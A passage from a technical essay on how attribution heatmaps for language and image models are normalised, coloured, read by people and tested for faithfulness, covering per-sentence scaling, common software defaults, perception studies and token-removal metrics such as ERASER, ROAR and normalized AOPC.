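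*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that activation on such a scale is informative. It reports that a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has most of its downstream influence when its activation is extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in each forward pass raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

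This partly answers the objection to activation maps, because a neuron's stronger activations do tend to matter more. But it strengthens the objection to per-sentence normalisation, because the activations that matter are extreme compared with the neuron's usual range, not with the other tokens in the sentence. Even if a neuron stayed within its unimportant middle range throughout a sentence, its map would still show a token in full colour.

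Activation also doesn't show what the neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John". The activation is negative in both contexts, so the neuron adds the opposite of its fixed vector. A map of the activation's size would also hide this change of sign.

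Some researchers already distinguish activation from influence. The highlights in *Scaling Monosemanticity* show only activation strength, and Templeton and colleagues treat a feature's influence on behaviour as a separate claim, which they must establish by intervening on the feature. *ADAG* (2026) describes each neuron twice, once by the text that activates it and once by the continuations it makes more or less likely.

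### An experiment with images

The cancellation follows from algebra, but measuring how much it affects real maps takes experiments. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the choice of scale for image classifiers. They trained a network on photographs with artificial tags added, then mapped where it recognised each tag, using 200 test images with the tag and 200 without. One version of the maps scaled each image by its own minimum and maximum. Another used fixed bounds for each tag, worked out from example images with and without it.

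The network had reliably learned two of the three tags, C and T. The table shows the results for these two on scales from 0 to 1.

| Tag and scale | Overlap with the tag, where present | Average map value, where absent |
|---|---|---|
| C, fixed bounds | 0.425 | 0.003 |
| C, each image by itself | 0.400 | 0.441 |
| T, fixed bounds | 0.446 | 0.001 |
| T, each image by itself | 0.414 | 0.267 |

The two scales gave fairly similar results on images that contained the tag. On images without it, maps with fixed bounds were almost blank, as they should be, while maps scaled per image had a good deal of colour. An evaluation that used only images with the tag would not have shown this difference.

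De Santis and colleagues mapped activation without multiplying it by influence, and their per-image version also subtracted the minimum, so their experiment is not an exact test of the formula above. No published experiment appears to have isolated per-sentence normalisation on text. An easy test would be to take a unit that detects something such as praise and compare the average colour of reviews with and without praise under the two scales.

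The result might depend on the type of unit. A sparse autoencoder's features are exactly zero most of the time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, fewer than 300 features out of a million or more were active on an average token. If a feature is zero throughout a text, there is nothing to rescale, and well-designed software would leave the text white. Neurons in most current language models are rarely exactly zero, so per-sentence normalisation would probably colour more of their background activity.

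### Reasons to scale each text separately

The main argument for per-sentence normalisation is contrast. If both example sentences shared a scale with 2.0 as full colour, "tolerable" would have a value of 0.01 and be indistinguishable from white. A reader who wanted to know which words in that sentence affected unit A the most would learn nothing from the map. Per-sentence normalisation works well for this purpose, as long as the reader does not also take the colours as evidence of a large effect.

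The other argument is that raw scores are often not comparable. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of methods for explaining image classifiers, takes absolute values and rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, because different methods produce scores on very different scales and the aim is to compare where they place relevance. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) also normalises each input separately, because some of its tests use fixed thresholds or fixed amounts of noise and would otherwise depend on the scale of the maps. These are good reasons to normalise when comparing two methods on the same input, but they do not apply when comparing one method's scores on two sentences, where the reader may need to see the difference in size.

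Sometimes proportions are the right thing to measure. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) used attribution scores to predict which objects people look at while they listen to a sentence. Setting negative scores to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 worked better than normalisations that kept the negative scores. Relative attribution suits gaze because gaze is also a proportion, and a person who looks more at one object has to look less at the others.

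Binder and colleagues call normalisation for the human eye and normalisation for comparing maps "non-equivalent goals". Dividing by the maximum suits the eye because it guarantees a limited range and visible colours. To compare maps from different models, they divide by the square root of the average squared score, which depends less on a single extreme value. This would not help with units A and B, because a common factor cancels under this normalisation too.

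### Putting the size back

The simplest remedy is a shared scale, which Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* for maps of diseased and damaged grain. They noticed that when software scales each map separately, the maximum of every map gets the same shade even if the scores differ drastically. They instead divide every map by one value fixed for the whole set of images. This can be the largest score in the set, but they prefer the 99th percentile, so that a few outliers do not make everything else pale.

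For activation times influence, the set used to fix the colour scale should include every unit and sentence that a reader might compare. With 2.0 as full colour, A's map of the "fantastic" sentence keeps its colours and the other maps become almost white. However, the colours now depend on which texts are chosen, and a new text may contain scores beyond the end of the scale. A user who also wants to see the pattern in a faint sentence can draw a second map next to the first and label it as having its own scale.

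Printing the unit's total under each map takes less space. "Total: 3.0 logits" and "Total: 0.03 logits" would distinguish A from B. A total can mislead when scores have different signs, because scores of 2 and −2 add up to zero even though both tokens had a strong effect. The largest absolute score avoids this problem, and the reader can multiply it by any normalised score to recover the original. A colour bar marked in logits gives the same information.

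None of these remedies corrects the scores themselves. Activation times influence can be a poor estimate of the effect of ablation, so a shared scale may make inaccurate numbers look precise. For a few important units, the researcher can set the activation to zero at every token, run the model again, and print the measured change in the logit next to the estimated total. This takes one extra run per unit. If unit A's estimated total is 3.0 and the logit falls by only 0.4, a reader who saw only the coloured words would have overestimated A's effect. Later layers may have compensated for the loss, or the slope may have changed as the activation fell.

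## Other choices between score and colour, and how readers take them

Dividing by a sentence's largest score discards the overall size of the scores but leaves zero at zero and keeps each score's sign. Other common normalisations can also move zero or change signs. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the words of "a fantastic overlong performance" attribution scores of 0.1, 2.0, −0.5 and 0.4, so "overlong" is the only word that lowers the logit of "positive". The table shows these scores after four normalisations. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared scores, is 2.10 here.

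| Normalisation | a | fantastic | overlong | performance | A score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Min-max | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Division by the L2 norm | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.24 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Absolute values, divided by the largest | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Negative scores set to zero, the rest scaled to sum to 1 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0 |

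### Where zero goes

Min-max normalisation stretches the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1:

n = (s − min) / (max − min)

The lowest score always becomes 0. On a white-to-red scale, "overlong" is therefore white, so it looks as if it had no effect, while a word that had no effect gets 0.20 and is pale pink. A blue-white-red scale is worse because white is at 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0.75 in this sentence, so "a" and "performance" are blue even though they raised the logit.

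Min-max normalisation with a blue-white-red scale can give a positive score the colour for negative words. *Getting started*, the guide to the text-colouring package TextHeatmaps.jl, has an example with sentiment scores for "I loved the concert but not the opening act", which run from −1.4 for "not" to 2.5 for "loved". "Concert" scores 0.3, but min-max maps it to 0.44, so it appears blue, the colour for negative words. A word in this sentence needs a score above 0.55 to look positive. The guide advises against combining min-max with this colour scale and offers a centred option, which divides by the largest absolute score and keeps zero white.

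Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, the documentation for an attribution library used mostly with images, gives similar advice. It shows a test pattern with values from −0.5 to 1.0 that looks mostly negative under min-max, because min-max maps zero to 0.33. Yet the library defaults to min-max with a blue-white-red scale, so users have to change a setting to get the recommended map.

Min-max scaling distorts a heatmap less when scores cannot be negative. *MINT* (2025), which describes a method for reducing false statements by models that process images and text, uses it to map attention over the patches of an image. However, the patch with the least attention still looks ignored, even if it received nearly as much as the others. If the weights ranged only from 0.0017 to 0.0018, the map would still use the full range of colours.

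### Evidence against the output

Taking absolute values makes "overlong" (0.25) darker than "performance" (0.20). A reader who takes colour as support for "positive" would conclude that "overlong" supported it more strongly than "performance" did, when "overlong" counted against it. The map is correct only if colour is labelled as the size of an effect in either direction.

*Quantus + NLP*, Sereda's tutorial for a library that evaluates explanations, takes the absolute values of the scores and divides them by the largest. This loses nothing for the gradient norm, which is never negative, but the tutorial also does it to integrated gradients, whose scores lose their sign. Its code for integrated gradients also omits the multiplication by the input's difference from the baseline. Sereda warns that the tutorial is a demonstration and not yet a working example, but people often copy code from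 tutorials.

Setting negative scores to zero avoids confusing the two kinds of evidence, but it makes "overlong" look irrelevant. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* does this because researchers generally consider negative scores unreliable, though it notes that they can come from strong mismatches between the words and the image. A map without them could still predict where people look, but it would be poor at showing why a model rated a caption as a bad fit for a picture.

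### Totals and text length

Scaling the scores to sum to 1 gives each colour a simple meaning, the token's share of the total, but that share depends on the length of the text. Suppose the relevant tokens' scores total 1 and each irrelevant token scores 0.001. With 1,000 irrelevant tokens, the total is 2 and the relevant tokens have 50% of it. With 10,000, the total is 11 and they have 9%. The relevant tokens' colour values are 5.5 times smaller in the longer text, although the ranking of the tokens and the ratios between the relevant scores are the same.

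Discarding signs makes this worse because small errors no longer cancel. If half of the 10,000 irrelevant tokens score 0.001 and the other half −0.001, they sum to zero and the relevant tokens account for the whole total. Setting negative scores to zero raises the irrelevant tokens' total to 5 and reduces the relevant share to 17%. Keeping the signs can also cause problems, because the total can be close to zero. If "overlong" scored −2.4 instead of −0.5, the four scores would sum to 0.1, and dividing by that would give "fantastic" a value of 20.

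The L2 norm is less sensitive to large numbers of tiny scores, because squaring makes them even smaller. If five relevant tokens score 0.2 each, their normalised values fall only from 0.446 to 0.436 as the number of irrelevant tokens rises from 1,000 to 10,000. But when the evidence is spread evenly over n tokens, each gets 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 tokens and 0.01 for 10,000, so long texts look almost blank.

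### Outliers and clipping

Many language models are designed for input that starts with a special token, and in some maps this token has most of the score. The other words then fade under these normalisations, as they do under division by the largest score. If a token with a score of 20 came before the four words, min-max would give even "fantastic" a value of 0.12, which is blue on a blue-white-red scale.

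The usual remedy is clipping, which gives full colour to every score above a cut-off such as the 99th percentile. In a text of 100 tokens where the highest score is 20 and the next highest, for "fantastic", is 2.0, the 99th percentile is about 2.2 by the usual interpolation, so "fantastic" gets a value of 0.92. In the five-token example, the 99th percentile is about 19.3, so clipping hardly helps.

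Captum's plotting function for images clips by share of the total instead. It adds up the absolute scores from smallest to largest until it reaches 98% of their sum, and gives full colour to the score at which it stops. This works well for a photograph with thousands of pixels, where the top 2% of the total may be spread over many of them. It would not clip the start-of-text token's score, which makes up 20 of the total of 23. A better solution for text is to leave that token out of the colour scale and print its score beside the map. Deleting the token entirely would hide the fact that it received most of the total score.

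### From embeddings and word pieces to words

Inseq (2023), an open-source toolkit for explaining generated text, offers several ways to reduce an embedding's scores to one per token. Besides the sum and the vector length, users can choose the mean, product, maximum, minimum or the score furthest from zero.

Summing the scores for a token's embedding can rank tokens differently from taking the scores' vector length. Suppose one token has scores of 0.6 and −0.6 for the two numbers in its embedding, and another has 0.1 and 0.1. The second token ranks higher by sum (0.2 against 0), but the first ranks higher by length (0.85 against 0.14). The sum is the better estimate of a token's total effect, because a token enters or leaves the text with all its numbers together. The length measures how sensitive the output is to the individual numbers, so it is large for the first token even though their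 effects cancel.

Scores also have to be combined when the tokeniser has split a word into pieces. By default, Inseq keeps the score furthest from zero, so a word whose pieces score 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 gets −0.7. Summing would give it −0.3, and averaging would give it −0.1. A rare word with four pieces that score 0.2 each gets 0.8 by summing and 0.2 by either of the other two rules, so it looks more important than an unsplit word with a score of 0.5 only if the scores are summed.

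Summing is the only one of the three that preserves the total, which matters for methods whose scores add up to the output. It also suits generated words. A word's probability is the product of its pieces' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of theirs, and scores that split a log-probability into parts should add up in the same way. Inseq multiplies the pieces' probabilities by default, but keeps only the most extreme attribution score.

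Software may also merge a whole passage and give it one colour. SHAP's *text plot*, a documentation page for a library based on Shapley values, explains that the plot groups tokens that interact strongly, as well as passages that the software left unsplit to save computation. The plot colours each group by its total score. In one film review, a passage of 82 tokens has a total of 1.306, or about 0.016 per token, and has the most intense colour in the text. The single word "ran" scores −0.396, about 25 times as much per token in magnitude, but its colour is much fainter. Readers can click on a group to see its total and number of tokens, but those who don't could easily take the dark block for 82 important words.

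### What common software does

The table lists default settings, except for Quantus, where it describes the tutorial's code.

| Software | Scaling before colouring | Treatment of sign |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, text | None, but clips scores to between −1 and 1 | Green for positive, red for negative |
| Captum, images | Divides absolute values by a cut-off that leaves out up to 2% of the total | Lost |
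| Inseq | Normalises when reducing to one score per token, then uses one colour range for all maps shown together | Red for positive, blue for negative |
| SHAP, text | Divides by the largest absolute score in the text, or in all the texts plotted together | Red for positive, blue for negative |
| Zennit | Min-max | Blue to red, but zero moves |
| Sereda's Quantus tutorial | Divides absolute values by the largest | Lost |

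Captum's text plot leaves normalisation to the user. Raw scores of 1.0 and 2.0 get the same full green, because the function clips scores above 1 to 1. The red for a score of −1 is paler than the green for a score of 1, with a lightness of 60% rather than 50%. Because of rounding, tokens with scores between −0.025 and 0.02 are pure white. If all 10,000 tokens in a text had the same positive score, dividing by the L2 norm would give each token 0.01 and make the whole map white.

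Captum's tutorial on film reviews divides the scores by their L2 norm, so the colours don't show the scores' original size. The tutorial adds up the normalised scores to get the number in the plot's "Attribution Score" column, so this number doesn't show the original size either, even though it seems to.

Inseq's common colour range has a similar weakness, because Inseq normalises the scores by default. Readers can compare texts on a shared scale only if the scores are in their original units, so users who want to compare effect sizes need to turn normalisation off.

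SHAP keeps the original units, so its shared scale works as intended, but a text's colours depend on what else is in the plot. When the review with the 82-token passage is plotted alone, its maximum score is 1.306 and "ran" gets 30% of full colour. The documentation plots it with two other reviews, one of which contains a score of −2.169, and "ran" drops to 18%. For models with several outputs, SHAP's plotting code draws each map on both the shared scale and the output's own scale. Hovering over an output shows the first version and clicking on it shows the second, so the colours can change considerably while the scores stay the same.

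### How people read the colours

Even a map with correct scores and a sensible scale can mislead if people misread it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. In the first, 50 crowdworkers read 150 sentences from English reviews with the words in shades of red. They rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers had chosen the shades at random, so any consistent influence other than colour had to come from the words, the display or the readers. The second experiment had 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. The third had 60 participants and used real scores from integrated gradients.

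In the first experiment, colour strength had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people broadly understood the maps. But word length also affected the ratings in all three experiments. English ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell, while German ratings levelled off after about 15. Schuff and colleagues suggest that longer words look more important because their coloured area is larger.

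Other influences appeared in only some of the experiments. In the first two, people gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, and their ratings rose as they worked through the sentences. In the first experiment, emotionally strong words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour, probably because people partly judged which words they would have relied on themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why it would be important. When plausibility affects how people read a heatmap in this way, it could lead them to miss surprising behaviour that a faithful heatmap should reveal, such as a classifier's reliance on exclamation marks.

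Participants also compared words with each other. One gave "best" a 2 because other words in the sentence were darker. In the first and third experiments, a word's rank within its sentence affected its rating even after controlling for the word's shade, but this effect did not appear in the German experiment. If readers generally compare words this way, a shared scale cannot entirely prevent them from overrating the darkest word in a faint sentence.

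Some participants seemed to treat very pale words as different in kind from words that looked white, although their scores differed only slightly. How values near zero are coloured therefore matters more than it might seem. Captum's rounding removes faint colour from words with small effects, and min-max normalisation can add faint colour to words with no effect.

The third experiment also compared the ordinary heatmap with two alternatives. One used the results of the first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and made their colours paler or stronger to compensate. This correction removed the upward drift in ratings but replaced the effect of word length with a different and equally large distortion. The other alternative showed each score as a bar, with the same width for every word and a fixed top and bottom. The bars removed the effect of word length.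 Neither alternative removed most of the other effects, including the effect of rank, which Schuff and colleagues had expected bars to reduce.

Bars seem safer than corrected colours. A corrected colour no longer corresponds directly to a score, so a reader cannot look it up on a colour bar. The correction also depends on data from one group of people reading one kind of text. But bars take up more space, which could be a problem for a prompt of several pages.

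### The influence of neighbouring words

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked whether the colour of one word changes how people read the next. They showed people 150 Wikipedia sentences, coloured by random scores for 64 people and by SHAP values from a real model for 36. To cover the full range of colours, they divided every SHAP value by the largest in the whole set, 0.405, rather than by each sentence's maximum.

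With random scores, the effect of a neighbouring word's shade depended on whether the two words formed a phrase. In "New York", a darker "New" made "York" seem more important, at least when "York" had a medium shade. A darker but unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important. With SHAP values, both effects came from the following word in a phrase, and which one occurred depended on the shade of the word that people were rating. Jacovi and colleagues think the results differ because the SHAP values of neighbouring words are related to each other.

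The evidence that neighbouring words matter is fairly good, but it is weaker for particular patterns. With random scores, the p-value was 0.002 for an unrelated word on the left, but 0.038 for a word on the left in the same phrase and 0.049 for an unrelated word on the right, both just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The study confirmed the effect of word length more clearly. It found no significant effect of sentence length or rank with random scores, another reason to be cautious about the claim that people judge colours relative to the rest of the sentence.

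Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep using single words as units. Colouring "New York" as one unit would remove the influence of "New" on "York", but readers may not know whether the colour represents a total or an average, as with SHAP's groups.

### Describing the map in words

Another option is to explain the map in writing. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built a web application that does this for the language model OLMo-2 7B. Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes a description from a picture of the heatmap and a short summary of its highest scores. It then lists the claims in its description, and a program checks them against the scores.

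The check passed 59 of 68 claims about gradient maps (86.8%), 56 of 61 about integrated gradients (91.8%) and 66 of 75 about maps made by removing tokens (88.0%). Roughly one claim in ten therefore failed the program's own check. Eidt and Feldhus call these percentages faithfulness, but the percentages measure whether the description matches the heatmap. An accurate description would score just as high if the heatmap had nothing to do with the model's behaviour.

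The check is also less strict than it sounds. In a published example about the capital of France, the description states that the word "of" connected "capital" to "France" and ensured that the model answered "Paris". The program accepted this claim because the average score of "of" was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. That score is evidence at most that "of" had some influence, not that it connected the two words or that the answer would have been different without it. For claims that have no number to check, the program uses Qwen to judge whether they are plausible, so the model is partly evaluating its own output.

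In this example, a claim about a token's highest score passes if that score is above 0.16, which is half the largest such score, 0.32. If the program always sets the threshold at half the largest score, a claim about the top token will pass in every map, however little that token affected the output. If the threshold is fixed at 0.16, true claims about a long prompt may fail because normalisation spreads the scores over more tokens.

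Eidt and Feldhus tested the application on 18 computer science students. The students gave the heatmap a median rating of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest in the study, and some found it confusing. They still answered almost all the multiple-choice questions correctly, and even novices averaged 95%. The study compared students with different levels of experience but did not compare maps with and without descriptions, so the descriptions may have helped or the questions may have been easy.

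## Do tests that remove tokens measure faithfulness?

To check whether a heatmap's scores are faithful, researchers usually remove the tokens it ranks highest and measure how far the model's confidence falls. Jantsch, Liu, Abbasi and their colleagues all compared methods this way. A large fall suggests that the model relied on those tokens, but it can also happen because the model wasn't trained on text with missing tokens.

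### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and random controls

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defined the two standard measures:

comprehensiveness = confidence with the full text − confidence without the top tokens

sufficiency = confidence with the full text − confidence with only the top tokens

Confidence here is the probability of the class the model predicted from the full text. A good map has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.35 without the two highest-scoring tokens and 0.80 with only those two. Comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.10, so the map looks good on both.

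Now suppose that removing two random tokens lowers the probability to 0.60, a fall of 0.30. A map unrelated to the model would then score more than half of the real map's 0.55, so the real map's advantage is only 0.25.

Removing random tokens lowers the model's confidence partly because it damages the text and partly because it sometimes removes important tokens. In a six-token review, a random pair includes at least one of the top two tokens 60% of the time, so the control removes much of the same evidence, and subtracting its confidence drop undervalues the map. In a 100-token text, this happens only 4% of the time, and the control mostly measures damage. One random draw is not enough in either case, and DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten.

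Their results show why the control is necessary. On a fact-checking task, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037 and random scores had 0.034. Without the random scores, attention's result could be mistaken for a small but real effect. LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text, much as ContextCite does, reached 0.212. On a sentence-pair task, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random scores (lower is better).

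These figures are averages over several cut-offs, because a map may be right about the top two tokens and wrong about the next ten. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Other researchers remove one token at a time until none of the N tokens is left. They call the average fall the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ f(full text) − f(text without the top i tokens) ]

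Deletion and insertion curves present similar information as a graph. For deletion, the experimenter removes tokens in order of their scores and plots the output at each step. For insertion, the experimenter starts with an empty text and adds the highest-scoring tokens first. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) plots how often the predicted class changes, so a good map has a large area under the deletion curve and a small one under the insertion curve.

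Deletion and insertion curves can give opposite results for the same method. For Llama-3.1-8B on long film reviews, integrated gradients had a deletion area of 0.169, slightly worse than 0.177 for random scores. Its insertion area was 0.128, clearly better than 0.172 for random scores. One possible explanation is redundancy, since a few tokens can be enough for a prediction even when the model could make it without them.

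### Text unlike anything in training

Removing tokens often produces text that nobody would write, such as "It was a !". The model's response to such out-of-distribution input may reveal little about how it processes a normal review.

Models can respond strangely when words are removed from their input. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a question for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One question about a passage, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", and the model gave the same correct answer with its confidence up from 0.78 to 0.91. A map that highlighted only "did" would have a sufficiency of −0.13, which counts as better than the 0 that the full question would score.

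The questions in that dataset shrank to 2.3 words on average. When people answered the shortened questions, their accuracy score fell from 81 to 32. They also showed little preference between these questions and ones shortened at random to the same length.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because ordinary training does nothing to lower a model's confidence on nonsense inputs. They fine-tuned the model to be less confident on shortened questions. The questions then shrank to 5.0 words on average, and accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same. This suggests that a good sufficiency score can depend on how a model handles nonsense inputs, which may have little to do with how it handles real questions.

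Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that a model's response to text unlike its training data depends heavily on its random starting weights and its designers' choices. Training data shapes only how the model responds to normal text. They don't accept the common form of the objection, that nobody can tell whether confidence fell because information was missing or because the input was odd. For a particular trained model, they write, there is no ambiguity, because the experimenter replaced some tokens and this changed the prediction.

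Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words by sentiment. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in that training. Every attribution score then depends on the model's output for the mask token, which is largely arbitrary. People expect a heatmap to show what the model learned from data, but this one would partly reflect the model's random initialisation. I think this is a stronger argument than the common version, because it applies even when the measurement is perfectly accurate.

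Test results also depend on how tokens are removed. Hase and colleagues compared five methods: deleting tokens, replacing them with the mask token, replacing their embeddings with zeros, blocking attention to them, and averaging over plausible replacements. With BERT on sentences from film reviews, using zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than using the mask token. Two studies that remove tokens differently can therefore report different comprehensiveness for the same map. Hase and colleagues recommend the mask token or blocked attention for models without special training.

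They also searched for the sets of tokens with the best scores by trying up to 1,000 random sets for each text and keeping the best one. This beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by as much as 21.5 points. A good score is unsurprising because, unlike a random control, this search uses the test to choose its answer. But the chosen tokens may resemble "did" in the question about Tesla. A high score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness if the method was designed to maximise it.

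### Retraining on the damaged inputs

One way to make damaged inputs familiar is to train a new model on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers and called the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Score the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a chosen share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
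3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with that of a network trained on images with random pixels replaced.

If the scores identify important pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does with random replacement.

The original network recognised 76.7% of the images in a large standard set. When Hooker and colleagues replaced 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it. Part of the gap between 0.5% and 63.5% may also come from the new networks learning to use pixels that the original had ignored.

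Under ROAR, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random scores. Only two methods did clearly better, and both combine many noisy copies of a map, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

ROAR's weakness, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a different model from the one that produced the map. In the earlier example of a classifier that relied on exclamation marks, a faithful map highlights them, so the experimenter masks them in every review and trains a new classifier. The new classifier learns to use adjectives instead and its accuracy stays high, so the faithful map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy is good evidence that the removed inputs mattered to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, the inputs may have been unimportant or redundant.

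Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the procedure to text and tried to solve the redundancy problem. In their example, "The movie is great. I really liked it.", the second sentence still shows the sentiment after "great" is masked. Their version, Recursive ROAR, masks a tenth of the tokens, retrains the model, computes new scores with the retrained model, and masks another tenth. If the importance measure is faithful, "liked" should get a high score once "great" is masked.

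They tested attention, gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on eight datasets, using RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) and an older type of network. No method was consistently best, and faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. For detecting diabetes from hospital notes, which contain a lot of redundant information, only the recursive version of the test showed that gradients did better than random masking. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and rarely improved on them enough to justify it.

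Recursion makes the change of model more serious, because each round scores the tokens with a newly trained model. The test evaluates a saliency method for a type of model and a dataset, so it can't show whether a particular heatmap is faithful. Retraining is also impractical for large language models. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes how fine-tuning a model on masked inputs avoids the need for it.

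Retraining can also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. The same could happen with text. If a method tends to highlight one word in positive reviews and three in negative ones, a model could learn to predict the label by counting masks. Accuracy would then stay high, and the method would look worse than it is.

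Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found an error in the other direction, where a map's ROAR score can improve without the map becoming more faithful. They altered finished maps using operations that did not depend on the model or the data, so the altered maps could not contain more information about the model. Their ROAR scores often improved anyway, and blurrier maps tended to score better. These experiments used images, and it is unclear what the equivalent of blurring would be for text.

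### Different models have different limits

Even if removing tokens did no damage, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would still have another problem, because the best possible score depends on how a model combines its evidence. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with four small models that each take four inputs and output 1 when all are present.

| How the model combines its inputs | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
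|---|---|---|
| Adds them with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Adds them with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Two pairs worth 0.7 and 0.3, where either input of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Two pairs worth 0.7 and 0.3, where both inputs of a pair are necessary | 0.65 | 0.925 |

For the model with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, removing the inputs in the correct order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the model that relies mostly on one input, the output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both maps are exactly right, but the second scores better because its model uses fewer inputs. An AOPC of 0.62 would be impossible for the model with redundant pairs and below the minimum for the model that needs both inputs of each pair.

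Comparing the maps with random orders doesn't solve this. Removing tokens in random order gives an average AOPC of 0.625 for both models that add their inputs. The perfect maps score 0.125 and 0.275 higher than that, so one still looks better than the other.

Normalized AOPC instead places each score between the limits for that model and text:

Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

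Both perfect maps now score 1, and random orders score 0.5 on average for both models. Real classifiers differ at least as much as these examples. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal, and twelve tokens have 479 million orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds up orders one token at a time and keeps only the most promising few. Keeping five orders at each step, the search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text with BERT. News articles needed 1,000 orders at each step before the limits stopped changing. The search can miss the true limit, and it has the same out-of-distribution problem, since the highest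 AOPC may come from an order that produces especially confusing text.

Edin and colleagues then compared rankings before and after normalisation, using twelve models and eight attribution methods. The table gives Kendall's τ between the two rankings, where 1 means the order is identical.

| Texts | Models, by comprehensiveness | Models, by sufficiency | Methods, by comprehensiveness | Methods, by sufficiency |
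|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Film review sentences | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Full film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Rankings of methods within a model mostly stayed the same, so the original AOPC is usually good enough to decide whether LIME or integrated gradients works better for one classifier. Rankings of models changed much more, except for sufficiency on sentence pairs. A τ of 0.25 means that three-eighths of the pairs of models changed order. Each figure is rather uncertain because there were so few models, but the overall pattern is clear.

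Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared models using unnormalised scores, including one by Hase and colleagues. In that study, some models were trained on texts with random tokens removed, so that such texts would no longer be out of distribution. On yes/no questions about passages, LIME's comprehensiveness was 52.0 points for ordinary models and 36.3 for the specially trained ones. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to the out-of-distribution problem, because unfamiliar text can more easily push a model's confidence to an extreme.

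Their own search results suggest that the highest achievable comprehensiveness fell while the quality of LIME's maps stayed about the same. The best score that any of their searches found fell from 72.8 to 47.8, so LIME achieved 71% of the best known score for the ordinary models and 76% for the specially trained ones. This calculation ignores the lower limit.

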